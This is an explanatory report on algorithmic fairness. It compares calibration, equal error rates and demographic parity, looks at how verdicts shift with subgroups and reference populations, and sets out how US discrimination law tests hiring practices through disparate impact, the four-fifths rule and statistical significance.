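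Other critics deny that fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in hiring without algorithms, we don't think a lack of calibration makes a process unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hu recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Benjamin Eva. An algorithm estimates the accident risk at 5% for drivers with good credit and 10% for drivers with bad credit. The true risk is 3.75% for all young drivers. For old drivers, it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. The scores are not calibrated by age, but both age groups have the same average score and the same average risk. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both. Hu replies that this is little comfort to an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a young driver with a risk one and a half times as high.

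Eva's preferred criterion, base rate tracking, requires differences between groups' scores to match differences between their base rates. It is weaker than calibration, but *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that it still conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) show that a different weaker version of calibration, which they call Spanning, avoids this conflict and keeps some of calibration's properties.

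### What a calibrated score can hide

Even if fairness requires calibration, a bank can use a calibrated score to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, so it scores everyone by neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. If Black applicants mostly live in neighborhoods with high default rates, the bank can reject nearly all of them, including many who are creditworthy. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods.

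An employer could do the same in the earlier hiring example by giving everyone in group B a score of 0.3. Since 30 of the group's 100 applicants are qualified, the score would still be calibrated. With a cutoff of 0.5, the employer would reject all 100, including the 10 who were certain to be qualified according to the more detailed score.

Hedden can accept this because he claims only that calibration may be necessary, not sufficient. But this limits what a developer can conclude from a calibration test. The developer also needs to know whether the model ignores available information that would distinguish stronger applicants in a group from weaker ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that inexperienced designers can leave out such information by accident.

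### The case for equal error rates

Defenders of equal error rates focus on the people harmed by mistakes, and the survey *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* collects several versions of their argument. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label harms a defendant more than a low-risk one, unequal error rates do more harm to the disadvantaged group. Srebro, one of Hardt's coauthors, describes such a group as "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

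Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring equal error rates encourages lenders to look for better information. If a lender's predictions are much less accurate for one group, it must either find better information about that group or make worse predictions for everyone else. Finding better information is more profitable.

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness concerns what the judge does. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. This could mean that the system treated unnecessary detention as a less serious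 mistake than wrongful release for Black defendants, and as a more serious one for white defendants. According to Hedden, Hellman treats a difference in this ratio between groups as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof.

The main objection is that these rates can differ even when the decision-maker treats everyone the same way. In Hedden's rooms, the predictor uses a single cutoff, yet the ratio of the two error rates is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain why this is common. Whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone depends on the cases near the cutoff, but error rates also count people far from it, so they shift with the number of clear cases in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

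Suppose prosecutors start charging many more Black people with minor drug offenses. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, and judges release them all. If this doubles the number of Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 45% falls to 22.5%. The rate has improved even though no judge has changed a decision and the policy has arguably harmed the Black community.

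Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cutoff to everyone. The cutoff depends on how the benefit of preventing a crime compares with the harm of detaining someone. If the benefit is twice the harm, judges should detain people with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime. The researchers illustrate the harms of departing from this rule with data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. If the right cutoff were a 25% risk, as they suppose, the best way to equalize false positive rates would be to use cutoffs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but its explanation only makes sense in this order.) Judges would then detain some white defendants whose risk was below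 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. Since most violence happens within communities, other Black people would suffer most of the resulting crimes.

The researchers also question the argument about incentives. A standard measure of predictive quality is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which is 50% for guessing. In their model of the Broward County data, it was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so worse information about Black defendants did not cause their higher false positive rate. The researchers could even equalize the false positive rates by discarding information, blurring Black defendants' scores until the measure fell to 57%. The Black defendants above the cutoff were then no longer the riskiest ones.

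These results show that unequal error rates are weak evidence of a biased rule or poor data. They don't resolve the complaint about harm, because wrongful detention harms a person whatever the shape of their group's risk distribution. The fairness of the single cutoff depends partly on whether mistakes do equal harm in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel assume that they do, but acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more harm to society, which could justify different cutoffs.

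### The case for demographic parity

Calibration and equal error rates both compare predictions with a record of outcomes. The main arguments for demographic parity are that this record is wrong, or that it is accurate but reflects past injustice.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), trace disagreements like this one to two assumptions. One is that the data accurately represent the qualities a decision should depend on. The other is that groups are equal in those qualities, so any difference between groups in the data comes from how the data were generated.

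The records in the hiring example list 50 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. They are compatible with either assumption, so the employer can't use them to determine which is true. An employer who trusts the records will conclude that the groups differ, while one who believes the groups are equal will conclude that the records miss 20 qualified people in group B, perhaps because managers gave them unfairly low reviews. In the earlier example, the employer met demographic parity by selecting 50 people from group B, of whom the records list 27 as qualified. If the records are right, 23 of those selections were mistakes, but if they miss 20 qualified people, as few as three may have been.

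*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves that if an institution systematically underestimates a group's scores, it will select too few of the group's members, and concludes that this strengthens the case for criteria that raise the group's selection rate. Biased records can also support criteria other than demographic parity. According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Blum and Stangl found that under some assumptions about how bias enters the data, requiring equal error rates can make decisions more accurate.

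The argument from injustice applies even if the records are accurate. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people's social circumstances affect how they develop their talents, so choosing by merit can carry earlier disadvantages forward. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools, an employer that adopts demographic parity will knowingly hire some people who can't yet do the job well. To justify that, we need the further moral premise that the employer should help repair a disadvantage it may not have caused. Friedler and colleagues allow for this too, since their second assumption can mean either that groups are equal or that we should treat them as equal.

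The standard objection to demographic parity is that it ignores qualification, so even a perfect predictor fails it when base rates differ. Someone who believes the groups are equally qualified can reply that a perfect predictor would pass, and that the objection assumes the recorded difference is real. But even if the groups are equally qualified, demographic parity doesn't check whether the employer chose qualified people.

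### Choosing a criterion by how the data were biased

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that the right criterion depends on what went wrong with the data. They start from Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, which depends on how a person's life would have gone in another group, something nobody can observe. Anthis and Veitch prove that in certain situations a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it meets a particular group criterion, which a developer can measure.

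| What went wrong | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: group membership affects whether the outcome gets into the record | Police and prosecutors record more of one race's crimes, although both races commit crimes equally often | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome: the outcome and group membership both affect who is in the data | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have lab tests | Equalized odds |
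| Selection on the predictors: a person's other traits and group membership both affect who is in the data | A bank has data only on its own customers, whose finances and group membership influenced their choice of bank | Calibration |

A counterfactually fair predictor can use only information that group membership doesn't affect. In the case of measurement error, that information has the same distribution in every group, so selection rates must be equal.

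Lab tests illustrate selection on the outcome. Suppose there are 100 rich and 100 poor people, and half of each group is sick. All the rich people get tested, but among the poor, only the 50 sick people and 10 of the healthy ones do. Among those tested, the disease rate is 50% for the rich and 83% for the poor. A predictor that detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people in both groups will flag 50% of the tested rich and 70% of the tested poor. It meets equalized odds and fails demographic parity only because of who got tested.

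With selection on the predictors, the bank's customers from different groups may have different finances. But among customers with the same prediction, group membership provides no further information about who will repay, so calibration holds. For yes-or-no predictions, Anthis and Veitch's version of calibration is equivalent to predictive parity plus the same requirement for people the model rejects.

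Anthis and Veitch tested the theory by adding an artificial protected group and each type of bias in turn to census income data. In each case, their counterfactually fair predictor met the matching criterion to within half a percentage point. With measurement error, it was also more accurate on unbiased data than an ordinary model (82.0% compared with 80.3%). Because they created the biases themselves, the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that biases in real data take such simple forms.

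To apply the approach, a developer would need to know how people came to be in the data and whether group membership affected who was included or what was recorded about them. Several biases may be present at once. A reoffending dataset, for instance, might miss some crimes and include only people the police arrested. In such cases, the theorem may not match counterfactual fairness to any of the three criteria.

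The developer would also have to accept that the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that changing a person's group would not change their true outcome. That excludes the case behind the argument from past injustice, in which worse schools left group B with fewer qualified applicants. The approach therefore assumes an answer to much of the disagreement that Friedler and colleagues describe. Finally, the developer has to specify what the person's life in the other group would have been. Anthis and Veitch ask, without trying to answer, what it would mean for Bob, a Black defendant, to have been white. Bob might have had white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents, and the family might or might not have lived in the same neighborhood.

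### How far the arguments narrow the choice

The arguments narrow the choice most when the developer can trust the records and people agree on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In that case, the arguments strongly support a calibrated score that uses all the relevant information, with one cutoff for everyone. In the hiring example, this favors the original model, which selects 38 people from group B, over the versions that select 25 or 50. Unequal selection rates would be a reason to investigate, but not enough reason to change the model.

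The developer often can't establish either condition. Better data could sometimes show whether the records are accurate, but no data can determine how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, or who should bear the effects of bad schools.

Hedden suggests that the remedy for injustice often lies outside the algorithm. If a city's congestion charge is hard on poorer drivers, the best response may be to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a government could leave an accurate predictor alone and reform criminal justice. But Hedden concedes that developers usually can't make such changes, and that modifying even a fair algorithm may then be right. Hedden also leaves open whether companies have the same duty as governments to reduce inequality.

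In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that the choice of criterion matters as much as this debate implies, because the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people. On this view, a developer who wants to know whether a hiring tool harms anyone has to study how employers use it.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* finds no consensus on which criterion should take priority, and notes that conclusions vary across philosophical and legal traditions. When a government makes the decisions, as in criminal justice, citizens can debate the choice of criterion through a democratic process. It is less clear how a private company should choose.

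## How the verdict depends on which groups are compared

Every group criterion compares one group's rate with another's, so a company that has chosen a criterion must still decide which groups to include, what to compare each one with, and whose records to count. The same model can pass or fail depending on these choices.

### Equal averages, unequal subgroups

Suppose an employer has 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of sex and group, and selects 200 of them.

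| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The employer selects half of the men, half of the women and half of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly by sex and by group. But it selects 40% of the women in group A and 60% of the men in group A. The impact ratio between them is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

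*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) names this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. In its more extreme example, a model selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. Such patterns can arise without anyone intending them, and the researchers found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. Equal opportunity has the same weakness as demographic parity. If half of each subgroup is qualified and the employer ignores qualification, the true positive rates are also 60% and 40%, and they average 50% for each sex and each group.

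Merging outcomes can also hide a gap. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort people in census data into three classes: low income with little education, low income with more education, and high income. The shares of men and women that the model put in the first class differed by 5 percentage points, but the shares in the second differed by 32. An auditor who compared only the first class with the other two combined would have missed most of the disparity.

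### The reference group and the population

Once the employer has decided to look at women of group A, it needs something to compare their 40% with.

| Women of group A compared with | Reference rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most selected subgroup | 60% | 20 points | 0.67 |
| All other applicants | 53% | 13 points | 0.75 |
| All applicants, themselves included | 50% | 10 points | 0.80 |
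| Men of group B | 40% | 0 points | 1.00 |

Researchers use several of these comparisons. Grazioso and colleagues take the largest gap between any two groups, which here is 20 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with everyone outside it, while Kearns and colleagues compare each group with the whole population. Ferrara and colleagues say these two comparisons usually give similar answers, especially for a small group. But in this example women of group A are a quarter of the applicants, and a cutoff of 0.8 flags the gap under only one of the two.

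The verdict also depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose the employer keeps the same selection rate for each of the four subgroups, but 90% of the applicants in each group are men. With 200 applicants per group, it selects 116 from group A and 84 from group B. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's falls from 1.00 to 0.72.

In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) want anyone who claims a model is fair to answer the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" They complain that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute argued about metrics and said little about the population. A version of COMPAS that passed a given test in Broward County could fail it in another state if, for instance, postcodes there were related differently to reoffending. They propose that activists,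 journalists, companies and others each assemble their own test data, and that developers report which of these tests a model passes. This makes it explicit that the verdict depends on the population, but somebody still has to decide which tests a model must pass.

### Why checking every subgroup is hard

An auditor can't avoid choosing which groups to compare by checking every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model would fail, because it would be unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong. They therefore consider only subgroups defined by a reasonably simple rule about protected traits, such as "women of group A".

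That still leaves many subgroups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 from three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. A dataset of 5,000 people would average fewer than two people per subgroup.

Searching through the subgroups is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is essentially as difficult as learning to predict the model's decisions from protected traits alone. In the example, guessing "selected" for men of group A and women of group B, and "rejected" for everyone else, is right 60% of the time, while no rule that uses only sex or only group does better than 50%. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can find such rules in every case, though ordinary learning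 methods often find them in practice. Kearns and colleagues used such methods to train a model on crime data with 18 protected traits, and its false positive rates were approximately equal across a large family of subgroups.

Small samples would remain a problem even with faster computers. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how many refusals a subgroup of ten people needs before an auditor can rule out chance at the usual 5% level. If the model refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine of the ten. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, even ten refusals out of ten would not rule out chance, and the subgroup would need at least 35 members, all of them refused.

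Checking many subgroups also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If women of group A had the same chances as the other applicants, a gap of 13 points or more would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff. But an auditor who checks all four subgroups this way should use a stricter cutoff. The simplest correction divides 5% by four, giving 1.25%, and the gap is then no longer statistically significant. The 20-point gap between women and men of group A, however, remains significant after the same kind of correction for all six possible pairs of subgroups, so the statistical verdict also depends on the reference group.

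An auditor who reports the largest gap will also tend to find more unfairness simply by dividing people into more groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into between five and 150 groups. Every common summary of the differences between groups came out too high, even when the true rates were identical. If the employer's true selection rate were 50% in all four subgroups, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 10 points on average. With 100 subgroups of 50 people each, the difference would be about 35 points.

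To account for small subgroups, Kearns and colleagues score each gap by multiplying it by the subgroup's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. If the maximum permitted score is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass. The weighting also discourages developers from collecting more data on small groups. A 70-point gap scores 0.007 when the group is 1% of the dataset and 0.014 when it is 2%, so a developer who gathers more records from the group can turn a pass into a fail.

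*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to count only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error. For women of group A, the gap with everyone else is 13 points and the margin is about 11, which leaves a score of about 2. With 25 people in each subgroup instead of 100, the margin would be about 22 points and the score would be zero. A developer who trains a model with a similar rule avoids sacrificing accuracy to close gaps that are only random variation. But a score of zero doesn't rule out a gap, so a real disadvantage in a small subgroup can go uncorrected.

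Himmelreich and colleagues set a minimum level of performance that a model must reach for every group, and they make the burden of proof an explicit choice. An "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while a "pessimist" rejects it unless the data show that every group is above it. Suppose the minimum is 80% accuracy and the model makes correct predictions for 17 of the 20 people in a small group. The plausible range for its true accuracy, about 72% to 98%, includes the minimum, so the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist rejects it.

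### Limited places and leveling down

Suppose the employer has only 200 places and gives women of group A ten places that would have gone to men of group A. The selection rate is now 50% for both men and women in that group. But across both groups, the employer selects 110 of the 200 women and 90 of the 200 men, which creates a 10-point gap between the sexes. Someone who looks at group A will call the change a correction, while someone who compares all men with all women will call it a new unfairness. The employer could satisfy both by also moving ten places from women to men in group B, but then ten men of group A and ten women of group B would lose places.

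The two sides may also disagree because they use different criteria. Suppose the employer in the earlier hiring example has 88 places. It could select 44 people from each group by replacing six applicants from group A who scored 0.5 with six from group B who scored 0.2. The true positive rates, previously both 80%, would then be about 74% for group A and 84% for group B. Supporters of demographic parity would see this as an improvement because the selection rates would be equal, but supporters of equal opportunity would object to the new gap in true positive rates.

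When places are limited, raising one group's selection rate lowers another group's. That loss alone doesn't make the change unfair, because keeping the original allocation also denies places to some people. Supporters and opponents of the change have to argue about who has the better claim to the places.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "leveling down" to mean making one group worse off without making another better off. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can have it flag more Black patients whose risk is borderline, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, the developer could still close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients,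 but more of their cancers would then go undetected and no Black patient would benefit.

Whether withholding a scan from a white patient is leveling down depends on whether someone else gets the scan instead. If the health service can scan only a fixed number of people, the scan could go to a Black patient, which would redistribute care. The earlier method, which equalizes error rates by hiding information about the better-predicted group, is clearly leveling down because it doesn't improve predictions for anyone else.

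Parity criteria permit leveling down because they don't specify the level at which groups should be equal. Selecting nobody satisfies demographic parity as well as selecting everyone. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, and that this raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. They observed this pattern with two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. An auditor needs each group's rate before and after the change, because the gap between groups doesn't show whether one group's rate fell.

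### Three senses in which fairness is relative

These examples may suggest that fairness is "relative", but that word can stand for three different claims.

The relational claim is that fairness is a relation between groups. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) uses a relational definition, under which people with equally strong claims to a benefit should have equal prospects of getting it, regardless of group. Under this definition, a selection rate of 40% is neither fair nor unfair until we know how people with similar claims in other groups fared. The verdict therefore depends on a comparison, but not on anyone's opinion. Whether a town is in the north also depends on what we compare it with, and there is still a right answer. Some ideas of fairness are not relational. The minimum standard that Himmelreich and colleagues propose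 requires the model to work well enough for each group, but not equally well for all of them.

Truong and colleagues note that the communities an AI system affects can have conflicting ideas of fairness. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that the rule "treat like cases alike" is empty until we decide which likenesses matter. People who accept the rule can still disagree about whether two applicants with different schooling are alike.

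The no-fact claim is that there is no truth about what is fair, so no answer is better than any other. Neither of the other claims implies it. People once disagreed about the age of the Earth, even though it had a definite age. Some disputes about fairness also depend on evidence, such as whether an employer's records miss qualified people, though one could argue that no evidence would settle the moral disagreements. Truong and colleagues leave those open without claiming that they have no answer.

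The argument for a regulatory definition depends only on a fairly strong claim about disagreement. Informed people must still disagree about what is fair after hearing the arguments, and the developer must have no special authority to decide for them. If both are true, the developer has a reason to look for an accepted procedure instead of waiting for a proof that one definition is correct.

The relational claim helps specify what a usable rule must contain, including the groups, the reference group and the population, but it gives no reason to take these from a regulator. The no-fact claim would weaken the argument. If no answer were better than another, nobody could criticize a discriminatory law as unfair. Someone who doubts that there are facts about fairness may also doubt that an elected legislature's rule deserves more respect than one a company invents. The developer might then have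 only self-interested reasons to follow the regulation, such as avoiding fines.

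## How discrimination law tests for unequal outcomes

Discrimination law has no single formula for fairness that a developer could copy. In the United States, Congress writes broad statutes, and federal agencies and courts interpret them. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* shows that each statute covers particular areas of life and has its own list of protected traits. The law on credit, for instance, covers marital status, but the main law on employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, does not. Title VII bans discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and most of the numerical tests come from disputes about it. Plaintiffs can bring two kinds of claim under it, disparate treatment and disparate impact.

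### Disparate treatment

In a disparate treatment case, the plaintiff has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court's *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) describes the steps courts use to look for intent. The plaintiff usually begins by showing that the employer rejected them and kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer then has to offer a legitimate reason for the rejection. To win, the plaintiff must prove that this reason was a pretext.

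Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions and lost each one to a white applicant. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on the judgment of its supervisors. The trial court found that Watson had not shown the bank's stated reasons were pretexts. The Supreme Court ruled that she could also challenge the promotion system for its effects, without proving that the bank intended to discriminate. If such claims applied only to standardized tests, an employer could escape them by adding a brief interview to a test. The same reasoning would apply to an employer who has a manager review a model's recommendations before deciding.

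### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Claims about effects go back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the requirements. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

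The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. **Statistical showing.** The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. **Justification.** The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
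3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

At the first step, a plaintiff must show more than an uneven workforce. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the plaintiffs compared the mostly nonwhite workers in an Alaskan salmon cannery's production jobs with the mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Supreme Court found this insufficient because many innocent causes can produce such an imbalance, and it required the plaintiffs to identify the practice responsible. Someone who sues over a hiring model would likewise need to show that the model caused the gap, rather than, for example, the way the employer advertised the job.

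*Wards Cove* also left plaintiffs with the burden of proving that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that in 1991, so the employer now has to prove that the practice is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity". Title VII doesn't define either term, and official readings vary widely. In *Select Issues*, its 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) expects a tool to measure skills that the particular job needs. The Office of Legal Counsel considers it enough that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

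Employers usually support this defense with a validity study. One kind compares applicants' test results with their later performance. Another checks whether the test's content represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist. A third checks whether the test measures a trait that matters for the job.

In the hiring example, 64 of the 88 people the model selects are qualified, compared with 16 of the 112 it rejects. That would be good evidence for the first kind of study, although a real employer would rarely know how the rejected applicants would have performed.

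Plaintiffs seldom win at the third step. According to Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, an employer who proves its practice valid and necessary will generally avoid liability. Defending a practice is still expensive, so employers have a strong incentive to avoid failing the first step, which is why the four-fifths rule became so prominent.

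### The four-fifths rule

Many employers used written tests in the 1960s, and the federal agencies that enforced discrimination law each wrote their own guidelines for judging them. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor replaced those separate guidelines with the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional.

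Under the Guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it has an "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group. The agencies therefore needed a quick way to identify adverse impact, and the four-fifths rule supplied it. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* breaks the calculation into four parts:

1. Divide the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied.
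2. Find the group with the highest selection rate.
3. Divide every other group's rate by that rate to get its impact ratio.
4. Check whether any ratio is below 80%.

In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other groups' rates by the white rate gives impact ratios of 85%, 80% and 75%. The rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indian applicants, because a ratio must be below 80% and the Hispanic ratio is exactly 80%.

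The Guidelines also settle several choices that a parity criterion alone leaves open. The reference group is the one with the highest selection rate, and the population is the applicants. Employers usually have to check only groups that make up at least 2% of the local labor force, their own workforce or the applicants. They compare men with women and racial groups with each other, but they don't have to compare combinations such as Black women and white men. The EEOC reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The earlier example with 400 applicants shows how a subgroup can still be affected, because the employer selects half of each sex and half of each group but only 40% of some subgroups. By 2023 the EEOC was also applying the test to combinations, and gave Asian women as an example.

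The rule came with exceptions from the start. A ratio above 80% can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The EEOC gives the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record. If national figures show that this disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 94%. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures cover a very large number of people and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. A ratio above 80% can also count if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying.

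A ratio below 80% may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women, the ratio is 67%, but the agencies would not ask for a validity study on that evidence alone. A low ratio may also be excusable if a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual mix of applicants. But if an employer has failed to keep records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

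The agencies described the ratio as a rule of thumb for focusing on serious discrepancies, and said it was not a legal definition. They preferred it to tests of statistical significance because it is easy to calculate and because those tests often miss real differences when an employer hires few people.

### Why courts look at statistical significance

According to Raghavan and Kim, an impact ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact. Courts have sometimes accepted a low ratio as enough for the first step, but have rejected others that came from small samples. They have also allowed claims to proceed when the ratio was well above four-fifths.

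Courts mainly consider whether a gap in selection rates between groups could have arisen by chance. The p-value is the probability that random variation would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had the same underlying chance of selection. Most federal courts treat a p-value below 5% as significant, according to the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). That threshold corresponds to a gap of about 1.96 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a gap produced by chance.

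In that case, Black plaintiffs challenged the Boston Police Department's hair test for drugs. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.99. But the gap was 7.14 standard deviations, far more than chance could plausibly explain. That figure may overstate the certainty because the department tested many of the same people every year, but the department did not develop that objection in the trial court.

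The department argued that a gap must also be large enough to matter in practice, as measured by the four-fifths rule, but the court disagreed. Maatman and Riley (2014), two lawyers who summarized the ruling, report that the judges thought the rule could give anomalous results, depending on how high the selection rates were. In the Boston figures, for example, the pass rates are almost equal, but Black employees were nearly five times as likely to fail. The judges also found no other accepted measure of practical significance. They were less worried about trivial gaps because proving that a small gap is statistically significant generally takes a large sample.

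The ruling settled only the first step. The First Circuit considered the other two when the case returned in 2016. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports in *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans* that the case could continue under the third step, because a jury could reasonably find that giving officers who failed the hair test a series of random urine tests would be as accurate as the hair test alone.

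Raghavan and Kim say that some courts, unlike the First Circuit, also require a gap to be practically significant, and that those courts may use the four-fifths ratio or another measure to decide whether it is.

### The hiring example under both tests

The hiring model selects 38% of group B and 50% of group A, so its impact ratio is 0.76 and it fails the four-fifths rule. To test whether the gap is statistically significant, divide it by its standard deviation. With n people in each group and an overall selection rate of p, the number of standard deviations is

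z = gap in selection rates ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × 2/n)

The employer selects 88 of 200 applicants, so p is 0.44. With n = 100 in each group, the standard deviation of the difference in selection rates is about 7 percentage points. A 12-point gap gives a z of about 1.7, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Now suppose a much larger employer selects 45% of 10,000 applicants from group B and 50% of 10,000 from group A. The standard deviation of the difference in selection rates is about 0.7 percentage points, so the 5-point gap gives a z of about 7.

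| | 100 applicants per group | 10,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, B / A | 38% / 50% | 45% / 50% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| p-value | 9% | Below 0.001% |
| Significant at the 5% level | No | Yes |

Each employer passes one test and fails the other. The agencies would generally treat the first employer's selection-rate ratio of 0.76 as evidence of adverse impact. The exception for small numbers might not help, because the EEOC reserves it mainly for cases where giving one job to a different person would reverse which group does better, and here seven jobs would have to go to different people. A court using the 5% level would probably want more evidence. With about 132 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the gap would have been statistically significant.

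The choice of statistical method can change the result even when the data are the same. The first employer's p-value of 9% would meet the 10% cutoff that courts have sometimes used. But Fisher's exact test, which courts also accept, gives a p-value of about 12%, which is above the cutoff.

The second employer selects 500 fewer people from group B than it would at group A's rate. That gap is enough for the first step under the First Circuit's approach. Under the Guidelines, the agencies would also have to decide whether the gap was practically significant, a term the Guidelines don't define with a number.

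### How the legal tests compare with the fairness criteria

Each part of the law has a rough statistical counterpart, but none of them is an exact match.

| Legal test | Nearest statistical test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Counterfactual test | Intent matters, even if the model never uses the protected trait |
| Disparate impact, step 1 | Demographic parity | A gap calls for a justification and is not in itself a violation |
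| Disparate impact, step 2 | Accuracy in predicting job performance | The employer doesn't have to show equal error rates or calibration |
| Disparate impact, step 3 | Comparison of selection-rate gaps between equally accurate models | The criteria judge one model at a time |

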